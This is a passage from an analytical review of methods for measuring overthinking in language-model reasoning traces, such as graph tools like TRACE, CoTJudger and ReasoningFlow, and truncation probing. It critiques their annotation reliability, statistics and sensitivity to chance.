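A TRACE graph depends entirely on how Gemini splits and labels the trace. Zhang and colleagues (2025) excluded four samples from one analysis because of errors in parsing Gemini's output, so formatting failures were rare. But they don't compare Gemini's splits or labels with those of human readers or another model.

Their one fully worked example shows why such a comparison would be useful. Qwen3-235B had to work out how much of a doctor's nine-hour day is left after nine 20-minute patient visits and ten 30-minute appointments. Gemini divided Qwen's trace into four sub-thoughts, labelled initial, verification, sidetrack and final, and all four had the correct answer of one hour.

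In the supposed sidetrack, the model considers whether the nine hours include breaks. It introduces this as a check for hidden details, so "verification" would be an equally reasonable label. The final sub-thought also checks the conversion from minutes to hours before giving the answer. Three of the four sub-thoughts therefore contain some checking, but only one is labeled verification because each sub-thought can have only one label.

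A test of another labelling model suggests that mistakes may be common. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5 chose among eight labels for passages of reasoning and matched the human majority in 64 of 84 cases (76%). If Gemini were equally accurate and its errors were independent, it would label all six sub-thoughts of the invented trace correctly only about a fifth of the time. This is a rough guide because the tasks differ, and human readers don't always agree either. For *ReasoningFlow* (2026), another graph method, a person corrected the automatic labels on 30 traces, which is a modest check but more than TRACE had.

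Gemini's instructions include the correct answer so that it can extract proposed answers in the same format. This could lead Gemini to treat a passing mention of the correct answer as a proposal, which would place that answer too early in the graph and make a trace look more like Explorer. All four models' traces went through the same process, so this bias alone probably wouldn't create the difference between the models.

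The other risk is that a backtrack could point to the wrong sub-thought, because the instructions number sub-thoughts from zero but tell Gemini to number the targets of backtracks from one. This mistake doesn't affect verifications and corrections, which always refer to the sub-thought immediately before.

Merging many graphs should reduce the effect of random errors but not systematic ones. The position of the right answer is probably the most reliable part of the results, because reading a date or a number from a passage is easier than deciding what the passage is for. The evidence that the right answer tends to come last in Late Landing is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much of the remaining text is verification, exploration or rambling.

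The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on computational linguistics. Zhang and colleagues kept the 2025 abstract's claims about the two patterns and the "primary drivers" of overthinking, and added a section on limitations. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), they said they used no human annotators. They also reported no error bars, explaining that greedy decoding makes repeated runs unnecessary.

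The stated reason for omitting error bars is only partly convincing. Greedy decoding removes the randomness in generating a response, but the patterns could still change with a different set of questions or a different reading by Gemini. Greedy decoding also risks the looping that Qwen warns about, and a model stuck repeating an answer could appear in the graph as one that checks too much.

*Towards Structural Understanding of LLM Overthinking* (2026), a summary of the work on Google DeepMind's website, has a different abstract. It omits the claim that thinking models are five to twenty times slower, but still includes both patterns and the claim about primary drivers.

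### Which models and questions the patterns cover

Zhang and colleagues say the patterns reflect the models themselves, largely regardless of the prompt. Their evidence for the Explorer pattern comes from only one model, Qwen3-235B. It is the largest of the four, but it also differs from the others in its training and was much less accurate than the other two Qwen3 models on the level 3 dates. Without a second Explorer model, it is impossible to tell which of these differences matters.

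Differences in accuracy could explain much of the contrast. When a model finishes on the right answer, that answer is also the last new one, unless the model returned to it after trying something else. Models that usually finish correctly will therefore tend to show Late Landing, however much they check. Qwen3-30B got 89.6% of the level 3 dates right and Qwen3-32B got 82.7%, so their pattern is roughly as expected. Qwen3-235B got only 52.5% right, so it could have found the right date and abandoned it in many more traces.

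R1-Distill-Llama-70B complicates this explanation because it counts as Late Landing despite getting only 36.4% right. That accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the description of Late Landing, in which the last node overwhelmingly contains the right answer. Both could be true if the calculation included only traces that found the right answer, or if the model did much better on other tasks. Comparing the patterns separately for correct and incorrect responses would help resolve this.

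The SimpleQA results also raise doubts about how stable the patterns are. Qwen3-235B answered only 15% of these factual questions correctly with thinking on, so the right answer can't have appeared often at any node unless the model repeatedly found and rejected it. Zhang and colleagues classify its graphs as Explorer, but describe the model as trapped in over-verification and often returning to an earlier answer. The balance between exploring and checking may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

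The patterns also cover only traces with at least three distinct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that with one or two answers, the graph is usually a line, with no branches to distinguish the models. The requirement excludes traces with one answer and those with exactly two, which alone made up 25.9% of Qwen3-235B's responses to the level 3 dates.

This probably affects easy questions most. The doctor's trace has one distinct answer, and so do the long responses to 2+3 that Chen and colleagues collected. R1-Distill-Llama-70B averaged 56 words of thinking on first-grade arithmetic, which is barely enough to propose three different answers. So the two patterns mainly describe questions on which a model changes its answer, although the clearest evidence of waste comes from questions where the answer stays the same. For easy questions, the useful part of TRACE is the count of loops at a single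 node.

### What a graph cannot explain

TRACE analyses only the text that a model writes, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to study the inner workings of models and learn why overthinking occurs. Its graph can show that a model proposed the right date and then checked it six times, but not why it kept checking. Training could have rewarded the habit, the model could be uncertain about its answer, or greedy decoding could have sent it into a loop, and the graph would show the same six loops in each case.

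Testing an explanation requires changing something and observing the effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) alters individual steps of a trace and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. In one example, altering a verification step changed the confidence of Nemotron3-Nano, an NVIDIA model, by only about six trillionths. Such a small change is much better evidence that a check is useless than the check's position in a graph is, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the check.

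Zhang and colleagues make one intervention, cutting traces off after each sub-thought and having the model answer from what remains. This measures what the later sub-thoughts contribute to accuracy. To identify a cause, researchers would have to change a suspected one, such as the training reward or the decoding method, and see whether the loops and branches become less common.

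## Other graph methods and how far they agree

TRACE is one of at least six tools that turn a reasoning trace into a graph. If several tools find the same waste in similar traces, the waste is probably real, but if their results differ, some of the apparent waste may come from how each tool defines a step.

### The shortest path to an answer

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, measured how much of a trace one could delete and still have a complete argument for the answer. GPT-5 does most of the work. It divides the trace into steps, gives each step a label such as inference, verification or correction, and finds the steps that state a full answer. Each step becomes a node with an edge to the next one, and the labels determine where CoTJudger adds shortcuts:

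- When a step corrects an earlier one, the shortcut runs from just before the mistake to the correction.
- When a check confirms an earlier step, the shortcut skips the check.
- When a check rejects an earlier step, the shortcut runs from just before the rejected step to just after the check.
- When a step tries another approach, the shortcut runs from just before the old approach to the new one.

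CoTJudger then lists the routes from the question to a correct answer, shortest first. GPT-5 reads them in that order until it finds one whose steps are enough to derive the answer, which Li and colleagues call the shortest effective path. If $|V|$ is the number of steps in the trace and $L$ is the number on this path, the redundancy ratio is

$$R=\frac{|V|-L}{|V|}$$

Here is an invented ten-step trace for the earlier question about the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068.

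| Step | What the model writes | Role | On the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068. | Restates the question | Yes |
| 2 | I'll count ten years first, then add the days left over. | Plan | Yes |
| 3 | Ten years is 3,650 days, which leaves 24. | Mistaken inference | No |
| 4 | That gives 22 March 1078. | Wrong answer | No |
| 5 | These ten years include three leap days, so they last 3,653 days and leave 21. | Correction of step 3 | Yes |
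| 6 | That gives 19 March 1078. | Right answer | Yes |
| 7 | 3,653 plus 21 is 3,674. | Check | No |
| 8 | February has two days left after the 26th, and 2 plus 19 is 21. | Check | No |
| 9 | Dates this old can be confusing. | Irrelevant | No |
| 10 | The answer is 19 March 1078. | Final answer | No |

Step 5 corrects step 3, so a shortcut leads from step 2 to step 5. The shortest effective path is 1, 2, 5, 6, and $R$ is (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6.

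Stopping at the first correct answer would save only four steps, though, because the model made its mistake in steps 3 and 4, before it noticed the leap days. $R$ measures how much an editor could cut afterwards, which is often more than the model could have saved by stopping sooner. It even counts a check that catches an error as redundant, because the shortcut around the rejected step also skips the check.

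A step off the shortest path may also be just as good as one on it. In a trace that Li and colleagues print, DeepSeek-R1 adds the first nine multiples of 5 and gets 225 twice, using two versions of a formula. The shortest path leaves out the first calculation and keeps the second, although either would be enough.

That trace has 21 steps, and GPT-5 merges five pairs of them because they repeat each other. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether $R$ uses the count before or after merging. With eight steps on the path, $R$ would be 0.62 with the count before merging and 0.50 with the count after.

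### Redundancy in 21 models

Li and colleagues gave 896 questions on mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning to 21 models. The table shows eight of the models. Tokens per step is one column divided by another. $R$ is an average over individual traces, so it differs from the ratio of the averages.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Steps | Tokens per step | Steps on path | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
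| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 4,160 | 10.7 | 389 | 7.0 | 0.333 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 1,080 | 21.5 | 50 | 9.1 | 0.336 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 451 | 21.8 | 21 | 11.9 | 0.368 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% | 5,147 | 13.4 | 384 | 8.9 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.9% | 5,077 | 93.1 | 55 | 12.0 | 0.688 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 79.6% | 3,403 | 91.9 | 37 | 10.1 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 4,313 | 149.8 | 29 | 12.4 | 0.780 |
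| Qwen3-Max | 85.3% | 6,955 | 181.2 | 38 | 46.8 | 0.865 |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had almost the same accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 used four times as many tokens and had a much higher $R$. The shortest path averaged between 7 and 13 steps for every model except Qwen3-Max, so differences in $R$ come mostly from how many other steps GPT-5 finds in the trace.

Qwen3-Max stands out partly because 95.5% of its traces contained more than two steps that stated an answer. This could be the looping that Qwen associates with greedy decoding, but the cause is unclear because Li and colleagues describe their settings inconsistently. They write in one place that they used greedy decoding for every model, and in another that they kept the default settings for models accessed through an API.

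Li and colleagues tested the paths by having GPT-5 rewrite each one as connected prose without the final answer, then giving that prose to the model that had written the original trace. The model reached the same answer 95.1% of the time. This suggests that the paths preserve most of the important reasoning, but the researchers didn't measure how often the model reached the same answer from the question alone. A model would often repeat its answer to an easy question without any help. The test also covered only three models and used the same traces on which they had developed CoTJudger.

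They also sorted what models do after giving a first answer into four types:

- Destructive revision replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.
- Superfluous verification goes from a correct answer to the same correct answer.
- Error entrenchment goes from one wrong answer to another, or repeats it.
- Effective backtracking replaces a wrong answer with a correct one.

In an example of superfluous verification, Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, finds that the largest of four integers is 59 and checks it properly, then repeatedly writes "Thus answer: 59" between further derivations. In an example of destructive revision, a small distilled model has to choose a humorous edit of the film title "Rain Man". It picks the correct option, "ruin man", then goes back and forth between the options and finishes with "rain men".

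Destructive revision was most common in distilled models, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking had by far the most superfluous verification. The sizes of these differences are hard to interpret because Li and colleagues describe their figures as fractions of reasoning steps, which cannot exceed 1, yet some are above 1 and one is above 2.

### Summaries in place of traces

The results for the Gemini models are probably not comparable with those for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5,147 tokens but only 13.4 steps, or 384 tokens per step, compared with 29 for DeepSeek-R1. Steps that long are implausible, because GPT-5 had instructions to split any passage with more than one reasoning action.

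The likely explanation is that the token count covers the hidden trace while the graph comes from a short summary of it. Li and colleagues took the text from a field named "reasoning_content" and do not say whether it held full traces or summaries. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of another graph tool, notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not expose its reasoning traces. When they needed worked examples for a Gemini model, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 traces instead.

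If Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden trace had as many steps per token as DeepSeek-R1's, it would contain about 180 steps instead of the 13 in its summary. The model could then be among the most redundant in the study. The comparison showing proprietary models as less redundant than open ones is therefore unreliable, at least for the three Gemini models. Using summaries also weakens the answer-retention test, because Gemini 3 Pro was one of the three models tested and a summary is already close to a shortest path.

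The number of tokens per step doesn't always show whether a trace is a summary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 21 tokens per step, which suggests that its tokens and steps come from the same text, but that text could itself be a summary. The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 avoids this problem because both models' full traces are available.

### Checks that repair errors

Many of the checks that CoTJudger treats as something to skip are useful. *ReasoningFlow* provides the best evidence of this, because its graphs are detailed enough to include checks on individual steps. A node is usually a sentence and sometimes a clause. The graphs use eight node types for the model's own text, including planning, reasoning, reflection and assumption, and 14 edge types. One edge type links a statement to the plan to verify it, and another, called "attack", links a statement to a later one that contradicts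 or corrects it.

The dataset contains 1,260 traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate topics. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-120b generated three-fifths of them, and two non-reasoning models generated the rest. The reasoning models made about 19.1 local checks per trace, in which they re-examined a step while still working towards an answer. They checked the whole answer 6.1 times per trace.

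Local checks that led to an explicit correction usually improved the reasoning. The original steps were correct 64% of the time, and their replacements 84%. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% of cases versus 5%). Not every "wait" or "let me double-check" should therefore be counted as over-verification. TRACE misses most local checks because its sub-thoughts have to propose an answer.

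However, these percentages cover only the checks that led to corrections, so we can't tell from them how many of the 19.1 checks were useful. A large share of the corrections also replaced steps that were already correct. A Gemini model judged correctness, and when people reviewed 153 of the errors it flagged, about 20% were not errors.

Models also abandon most of their mistakes. Among the reasoning models, 79.6% of incorrect steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. This fits CoTJudger's finding that much of a trace lies off the path to the answer. However, some of that text is failed work that the model detected and abandoned, which is a normal part of solving a hard problem.

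### What counts as a node

The other tools divide traces differently, which affects what they can count as overthinking. In ReJump, a node is a partial solution, and the graph records the order in which the model visits these nodes by calculating, verifying or backtracking. Zeng and colleagues define the overthinking rate as the share of derived solutions that come after the first correct one. Visits that only verify a solution do not count, so the ten-step trace above has an overthinking rate of zero, even though its $R$ is 0.6.

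*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, which turns a reasoning trace into a tree. It splits the trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and a language model matches each piece to one or more stages in an outline of the solution. Each match becomes a node, and the tree gets a new branch when the reasoning returns to an earlier stage.

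Jiang and colleagues used these trees to predict whether an answer was correct. On balanced sets of right and wrong answers from five models, predictions based on the trees were about 5.6 percentage points more accurate than those based on response length alone. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, the gain was up to 15 points. But a tree's structure may predict errors only because it reflects how hard the question was, so these results do not show which steps were unnecessary.

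Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, attribute only 6.6% of steps to verification and exploration, and 49.0% to "path inefficiency". The 6.6% figure seems to contradict the view that checking is a main form of overthinking, largely because of how the categories are defined. Their tool, CoT2Graph, first merges passages that repeat each other, and the steps saved by merging make up the 6.6%. It then removes other steps that GPT-5 Mini judged redundant or irrelevant and looks for a more efficient order. A needless check worded differently from earlier steps would therefore usually count as path inefficiency.

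| Tool | What a node is | What happens to a check that confirms the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE (Zhang and colleagues) | A distinct answer | It becomes a loop at that answer |
| CoTJudger (Li and colleagues) | A single reasoning action | It counts as redundant if it is off the shortest path |
| *ReasoningFlow* | A sentence or clause | It stays in the graph, with no judgment about waste |
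| ReJump (Zeng and colleagues) | A partial solution | It adds to the verification rate but not the overthinking rate |
| LCoT2Tree (Jiang and colleagues) | A passage matched to a stage of the solution | It gets a verification edge, often on a new branch |
| CoT2Graph (Banfi and colleagues) | A passage, normally of at least 100 characters | It merges with an earlier passage if it repeats it, and otherwise depends on GPT-5 Mini's judgment |

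Tools that both measure redundancy can rank models differently. Li and colleagues report a higher redundancy ratio for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (0.754) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.710). Banfi and colleagues find the reverse, with total losses of 41.0% for the larger model and 59.9% for the smaller one. The two studies used different questions and different graphs, and either difference could explain the reversal.

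Researchers also disagree about whether patterns depend more on the model or the task. Zhang and colleagues attribute their Explorer and Late Landing patterns mainly to the models. In the *ReasoningFlow* data, traces group by task more than by model, and the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are much more alike than those of the ordinary models related to them. Zeng and colleagues find differences between tasks and between models. All five of their models tried more solutions on an arithmetic puzzle than on standard mathematics problems, but DeepSeek-R1 explored more widely than Grok 3 Mini Beta, an xAI model with similar accuracy.

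### How reliable the annotation is

People can apply a detailed scheme consistently. For *ReasoningFlow*, four annotators labeled 31 traces, with two assigned to each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.885 for nodes and 0.919 for edges. The annotators had also written the paper, and they were given traces already divided into nodes, so the result shows that experts can agree on what a step does once its boundaries are set.

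Language models, which annotated nearly all of the data, are less reliable. The best Gemini model reached an alpha of only 0.677 with the human annotators on edges. For 289 of the 1,260 traces, repeated API failures forced a switch to a weaker model, whose alpha was 0.607.

The finding that most errors have no connection to the final answer looks solid, but the sizes of the smaller categories depend heavily on which model draws the graph's edges. When GPT-5.1 relabelled DeepSeek-R1's traces on competition mathematics, the share of unconnected errors rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%, while the share of errors that led to a wrong final answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

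The evidence for the other tools is weaker. Running CoTJudger three times on the same traces gave similar results, but this shows only that GPT-5 is consistent. Zeng and colleagues inspected ReJump's graphs by hand and judged 80% to 81% correct on standard mathematics problems. On the arithmetic puzzle, ReJump's graphs closely matched 82 reference graphs. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted the test traces from those reference graphs and then extracted ReJump's graphs from the traces, so the test was probably too easy.

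Banfi and colleagues compared their automatic labels with a majority vote on 95 edges from three traces, and the two agreed 85.3% of the time. One of the three voters was a language model. More importantly, the automatic annotator had labelled only one of these edges as repetition. Their 6.6% figure depends on that label, so it is essentially untested.

Banfi and colleagues also tried several ways of dividing traces by meaning, but none gave stable enough boundaries, so they split the text at phrases such as "therefore" and "however" and merged very short pieces. Measures that count steps can give quite different redundancy for the same text if one tool divides a long check into five steps and another treats it as one.

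### Relations in the text and causal dependence

Even perfect annotation would only describe how sentences appear to depend on each other. A sentence can begin with "therefore" and refer to an earlier result even if the model would have written the same sentence without that result. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced ways to measure which sentences actually influence later ones.

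Their resampling method has a model continue a trace 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They keep the continuations from before the sentence that begin with something different in meaning, and compare the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'\mid T\not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

$S$ is the original sentence, $T$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without $S$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions of answers differ, and is zero if the sentence makes no difference. By this measure, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt, including those that led the model to backtrack, mattered more than sentences that carried out calculations. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still score low, because the model would have done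 it anyway once it had chosen a plan.

A second method traces the influence of one sentence on another. The researchers block the model's attention to one sentence, so later text can't draw on it directly, and measure how much the word probabilities in each later sentence change.

*ReasoningFlow* applied this blocking method to QwQ-32B and an ordinary Qwen model, and tested whether the causal scores could predict the edges in its graphs. The scores did little better than linking each step to the ones closest to it. In a manual review of 30 strong causal links with no matching edge, fewer than a quarter were due to annotation mistakes. The logical structure a reader sees in a trace is therefore a poor guide to this measure of dependence, and CoTJudger's shortest path may omit steps that influenced the model.

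The causal measure is imperfect too. Blocking attention creates conditions that never occur in normal use, which could distort the model's predictions. Across the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, all from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scores from blocking attention had an average correlation of only 0.20 with scores from resampling. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Noise in the causal scores could therefore explain some of their mismatch with the text.

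These experiments also leave out the part of the trace where overthinking is easiest to suspect. Bogdan and colleagues analysed sentences only up to the point where the model settled on an answer, giving the same one in more than 98% of continuations. They also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Their results therefore show which sentences matter while the answer to a fairly hard problem is still in doubt, but not whether later checks have any effect.

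## Cutting a trace short to see when the answer appears

To test whether a model still needed a passage in its trace, researchers cut the trace off before that passage and force the model to answer from the remaining prefix. They repeat this at many points along the same trace to see when the answer appears. This test is more direct than labelling the passage as a check, which doesn't show whether the model still needed it.

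### How truncation probing works

The model first writes a complete trace. The researcher cuts it at a sentence end, a line break or a fixed number of tokens, adds the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, and usually adds the opening words of an answer. The model then completes the answer. An empty prefix shows what the model can answer without a trace, and the full trace shows what it answers after all its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites an early use of the method in 2023, when Lanham and others tested whether models rely on the reasoning they write.

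Cutting the same trace at different points keeps the model, the question and the wording of the trace the same. If the answer changes between the cuts at 500 and 1,000 tokens, the cause is either the 500 added tokens or chance in generating the answer. Comparing separate long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of added tokens in this way, because the wording also differs.

Cutting a trace short forces the model to answer at a point where it didn't choose to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested how much this matters for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They cut traces at 160 points and ended the thinking without adding the opening words of an answer. In 69.4% of cases, the model gave no final answer within 220 tokens and tended to resume reasoning. In the other cases, its answer and the one it gave when those words were added were both right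 or both wrong 85.7% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues define commitment as the probability that a model's answer would be correct if it stopped reasoning now. Truncation probing measures commitment, which can be very different from the probability that the model will finish with the right answer. In 90 traces that had already reached the right answer, the researchers inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right only 32.2% of the time. When the model could continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the insertion. A forced answer may therefore repeat the latest claim in the trace before the model has had a chance to check it.

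The results also depend on how many tokens the model can use for its answer. Zhou and colleagues allowed 48, which is enough for a number but not for much working. Guan and colleagues, in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, allowed up to 4,096 and didn't count them as thinking. With an empty trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still solved 81.6% of the MATH500 problems in their study, which suggests that it did much of the working in its answer. Their results may therefore make the trace seem less necessary than it is.

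### The point of highest accuracy

Guan and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three R1-Distill models on 963 questions from AIME, MATH500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Each model wrote 16 traces per question. The researchers cut each trace into steps of about 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at every cut to estimate the model's accuracy at that point.

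For a trace with $n$ steps, $P(k)$ is the share of correct answers after the first $k$ steps and $L(k)$ is the number of thinking tokens in those steps. If $P_{\max}$ is the best score at any cut, including the empty prefix and the full trace, the reference point $k^*$ is the first cut that reaches it:

$$k^*=\min\{k:P(k)=P_{\max}\}$$

The Overthinking Ratio (OR) is the share of thinking tokens after that point, and Accuracy Degradation (AD) is the accuracy lost between that point and the end of the trace:

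$$\text{OR}=1-\frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}\qquad\qquad \text{AD}=P(k^*)-P(n)$$

AD can't be negative, because the end of the trace is one of the candidates for $k^*$. It measures the loss relative to the best point, so it can be large even when thinking helps a lot overall. In this study, average accuracy was 36.3% with an empty trace and 72.3% with a full one.

These are averages over the six models. The last column divides AD by the share of questions the models got wrong after full thinking.

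| Benchmark | Accuracy after full thinking | OR | AD (points) | AD as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 | 15% |
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 | 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 | 46% |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 | 33% |
| Average | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.03 | 32% |

On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the point of highest accuracy, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 points lower than at its peak. MATH500 had the most surplus text and the smallest loss, while GPQA had by far the largest loss. Part of this contrast arises because the models got only about 5% of MATH500 wrong, so the loss there could hardly have exceeded 5 points. As a share of errors, the loss on MATH500 is close to that on LiveCodeBench.

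A model with a high OR doesn't necessarily have a high AD. Qwen3-30B had the highest average OR (74.4%) but the lowest AD (5.64 points), and the two measures were weakly negatively correlated across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Most late steps didn't change accuracy, but among those that did, decreases became more common relative to increases.

Two traces by the same model on the same question also differed, by an average of 20 points in OR and 10 points in AD, so neither measure is a fixed property of the question.

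### The first correct prefix

Caldarella and colleagues looked for the shortest prefix of each trace from which the model gives the right answer. They cut the trace at its line breaks and added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to each prefix, followed by the start of a boxed final answer. They count everything after the shortest correct prefix as overthinking, and call it verbose if the full trace also ends in the right answer and harmful if it ends in a wrong one. The harmful rate is the share of all questions that end in harmful overthinking.

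They tested five vision-language models on six benchmarks of questions about images. Many questions needed no trace. VL-Rethinker, for example, answered 82.4% of AI2D's questions about diagrams correctly with an empty trace and 83.6% with a full one. They also tested two language models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text questions. The average Qwen3 trace on AIME 2025 had 372.5 steps, but stopping at the first prefix that gave a correct answer would have reduced this to 29.9.

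The table shows some of their results, with the gain calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, first correct prefix | Gain (points) | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, AI2D | 83.6% | 90.7% | 7.1 | 7.1% |
| VL-Rethinker, VMCBench | 79.2% | 87.0% | 7.8 | 7.8% |
| VL-Rethinker, MathVista | 73.0% | 84.9% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| VL-Rethinker, MMStar | 63.0% | 76.7% | 13.7 | 13.7% |
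| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3 | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1 | 22.1% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.4 | 33.3% |

The last two columns match, apart from rounding, because they measure the same thing. If the final answer is correct, the trace has at least one correct prefix, namely the whole trace. Stopping at the first correct prefix therefore keeps every right answer and adds the traces that contained a right answer but ended on a wrong one. Those added traces are exactly the harmful cases:

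$$\text{accuracy at first correct prefix}-\text{accuracy of full trace}=\text{harmful rate}$$

So the large gains from stopping in time are not separate evidence that harmful overthinking is common. *ThinkBrake* (2025) uses the same rule. It forces an answer at every sentence boundary and counts a failure as recoverable if any of those answers is correct. It reports that perfect stopping would recover 61% of failures on AIME.

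This method, called oracle stopping, requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it gives only an upper bound on what a real stopping rule could achieve.

Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. Among questions for which a right answer appeared somewhere in the trace, the rate was 0.24 for free-form and 0.11 for multiple-choice. They attribute this to the lack of a fixed list of options, which gives a model more ways to drift from a right answer. But the two formats used different questions, so the free-form ones may also have been harder or had longer traces.

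### One curve through both measures

Here is an invented curve for a trace of 2,000 tokens, with 16 answers at each of nine cuts.

| Thinking tokens kept | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 1,750 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 16 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 12 |

The highest score is 15 out of 16, and the model first reaches it at 1,000 tokens. OR is therefore 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 50%, and AD is 15/16 − 12/16, or 18.75 percentage points.

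Caldarella and colleagues would have only one answer at each cut. Suppose the answer is wrong with an empty trace and correct at 250 tokens. The first correct prefix is then 250 tokens long, and the remaining 1,750 tokens count as overthinking, even though the model had less than a one-in-three chance of answering correctly at the 250-token cut. If the answers at different cuts are independent, there is an 81% chance that a correct one appears by 500 tokens, long before accuracy peaks.

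Whether the overthinking is verbose or harmful depends on whether a single final answer is correct. If 12 out of 16 answers are correct at the end, about three-quarters of traces with this curve would be verbose and a quarter harmful.

### How much is luck

Both measures can show harm where there is none. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of thirty cuts, so further reasoning makes no difference. With 16 answers per cut, the highest accuracy among the thirty cuts would average about 75% by chance, and AD would average about 25 points. With one independent answer per cut, nearly every trace would contain a right answer somewhere, but half would end on a wrong one and count as harmful.

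Real models are often much more certain than this, so chance matters less. Guan and colleagues tested how much their results depend on chance by recalculating them with fewer answers per cut.

| Answers per cut | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 74.69% | 69.09% | 66.22% | 64.34% |
| AD (points) | 11.07 | 9.87 | 9.34 | 9.03 |

Both measures fall as the number of answers increases. OR falls because, with few answers, an early cut can easily get a perfect score by chance, and the rule always picks the earliest of the best cuts. Neither measure had levelled off at 16 answers, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that 16 may not be enough to find the true best point.

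The four values of AD lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers. Extending that line to an unlimited number of answers gives a rough estimate of 7 points for AD, which suggests that most of the 9.03 points is not due to noise in the answers. OR doesn't follow such a simple pattern and could fall considerably further. The published 95% intervals (63.1% to 65.6% for OR and 8.4 to 9.7 points for AD) don't account for this noise, because the calculation treats the measured accuracy at each cut as exact.

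The differences between benchmarks are also consistent with luck explaining some of the AD, but not all of it. As a share of errors, AD was highest on GPQA, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and lowest on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. But AD still made up a third of the errors on LiveCodeBench, where a model can't guess a working program.

This problem affects Caldarella and colleagues more because they collect only one answer per cut. On text questions they also have many more cuts, with traces averaging between 125 and 514 steps, compared with about 32 for Guan and colleagues. They argue against random guessing because the harmful rate is lower on multiple-choice questions, where guesses succeed more often. This is a reasonable argument against blind guessing, but a model can also switch between two plausible answers to a free-form question.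 If the free-form traces were longer, they also gave the model more chances to produce a right answer.

Their robustness checks, which used VL-Rethinker on the MathVision benchmark, varied the random seed, the wording that forces an answer, and the model that extracts the answer from the text. The questions kept nearly the same order when ranked by the length of the first correct prefix, and the final answers tended to be correct on the same questions. Changing the forcing text affected the ranking most. These checks show that the measurement is repeatable, but not that a model knew an answer when it first gave it, since a question that is easy to guess would remain so under every condition.

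Caldarella and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last correct prefix with the final trace in 4,842 harmful cases. Visual and logical errors were far more common than calculation errors. In one convincing example, the model first gives the correct count of 6, then concludes that two bricks are missing and answers 5. But the judging model had to choose an error category even in ambiguous cases, and there was no category for lucky guesses, so we can't tell from the overall results how many of the early answers were lucky.

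### Stricter rules for counting an answer

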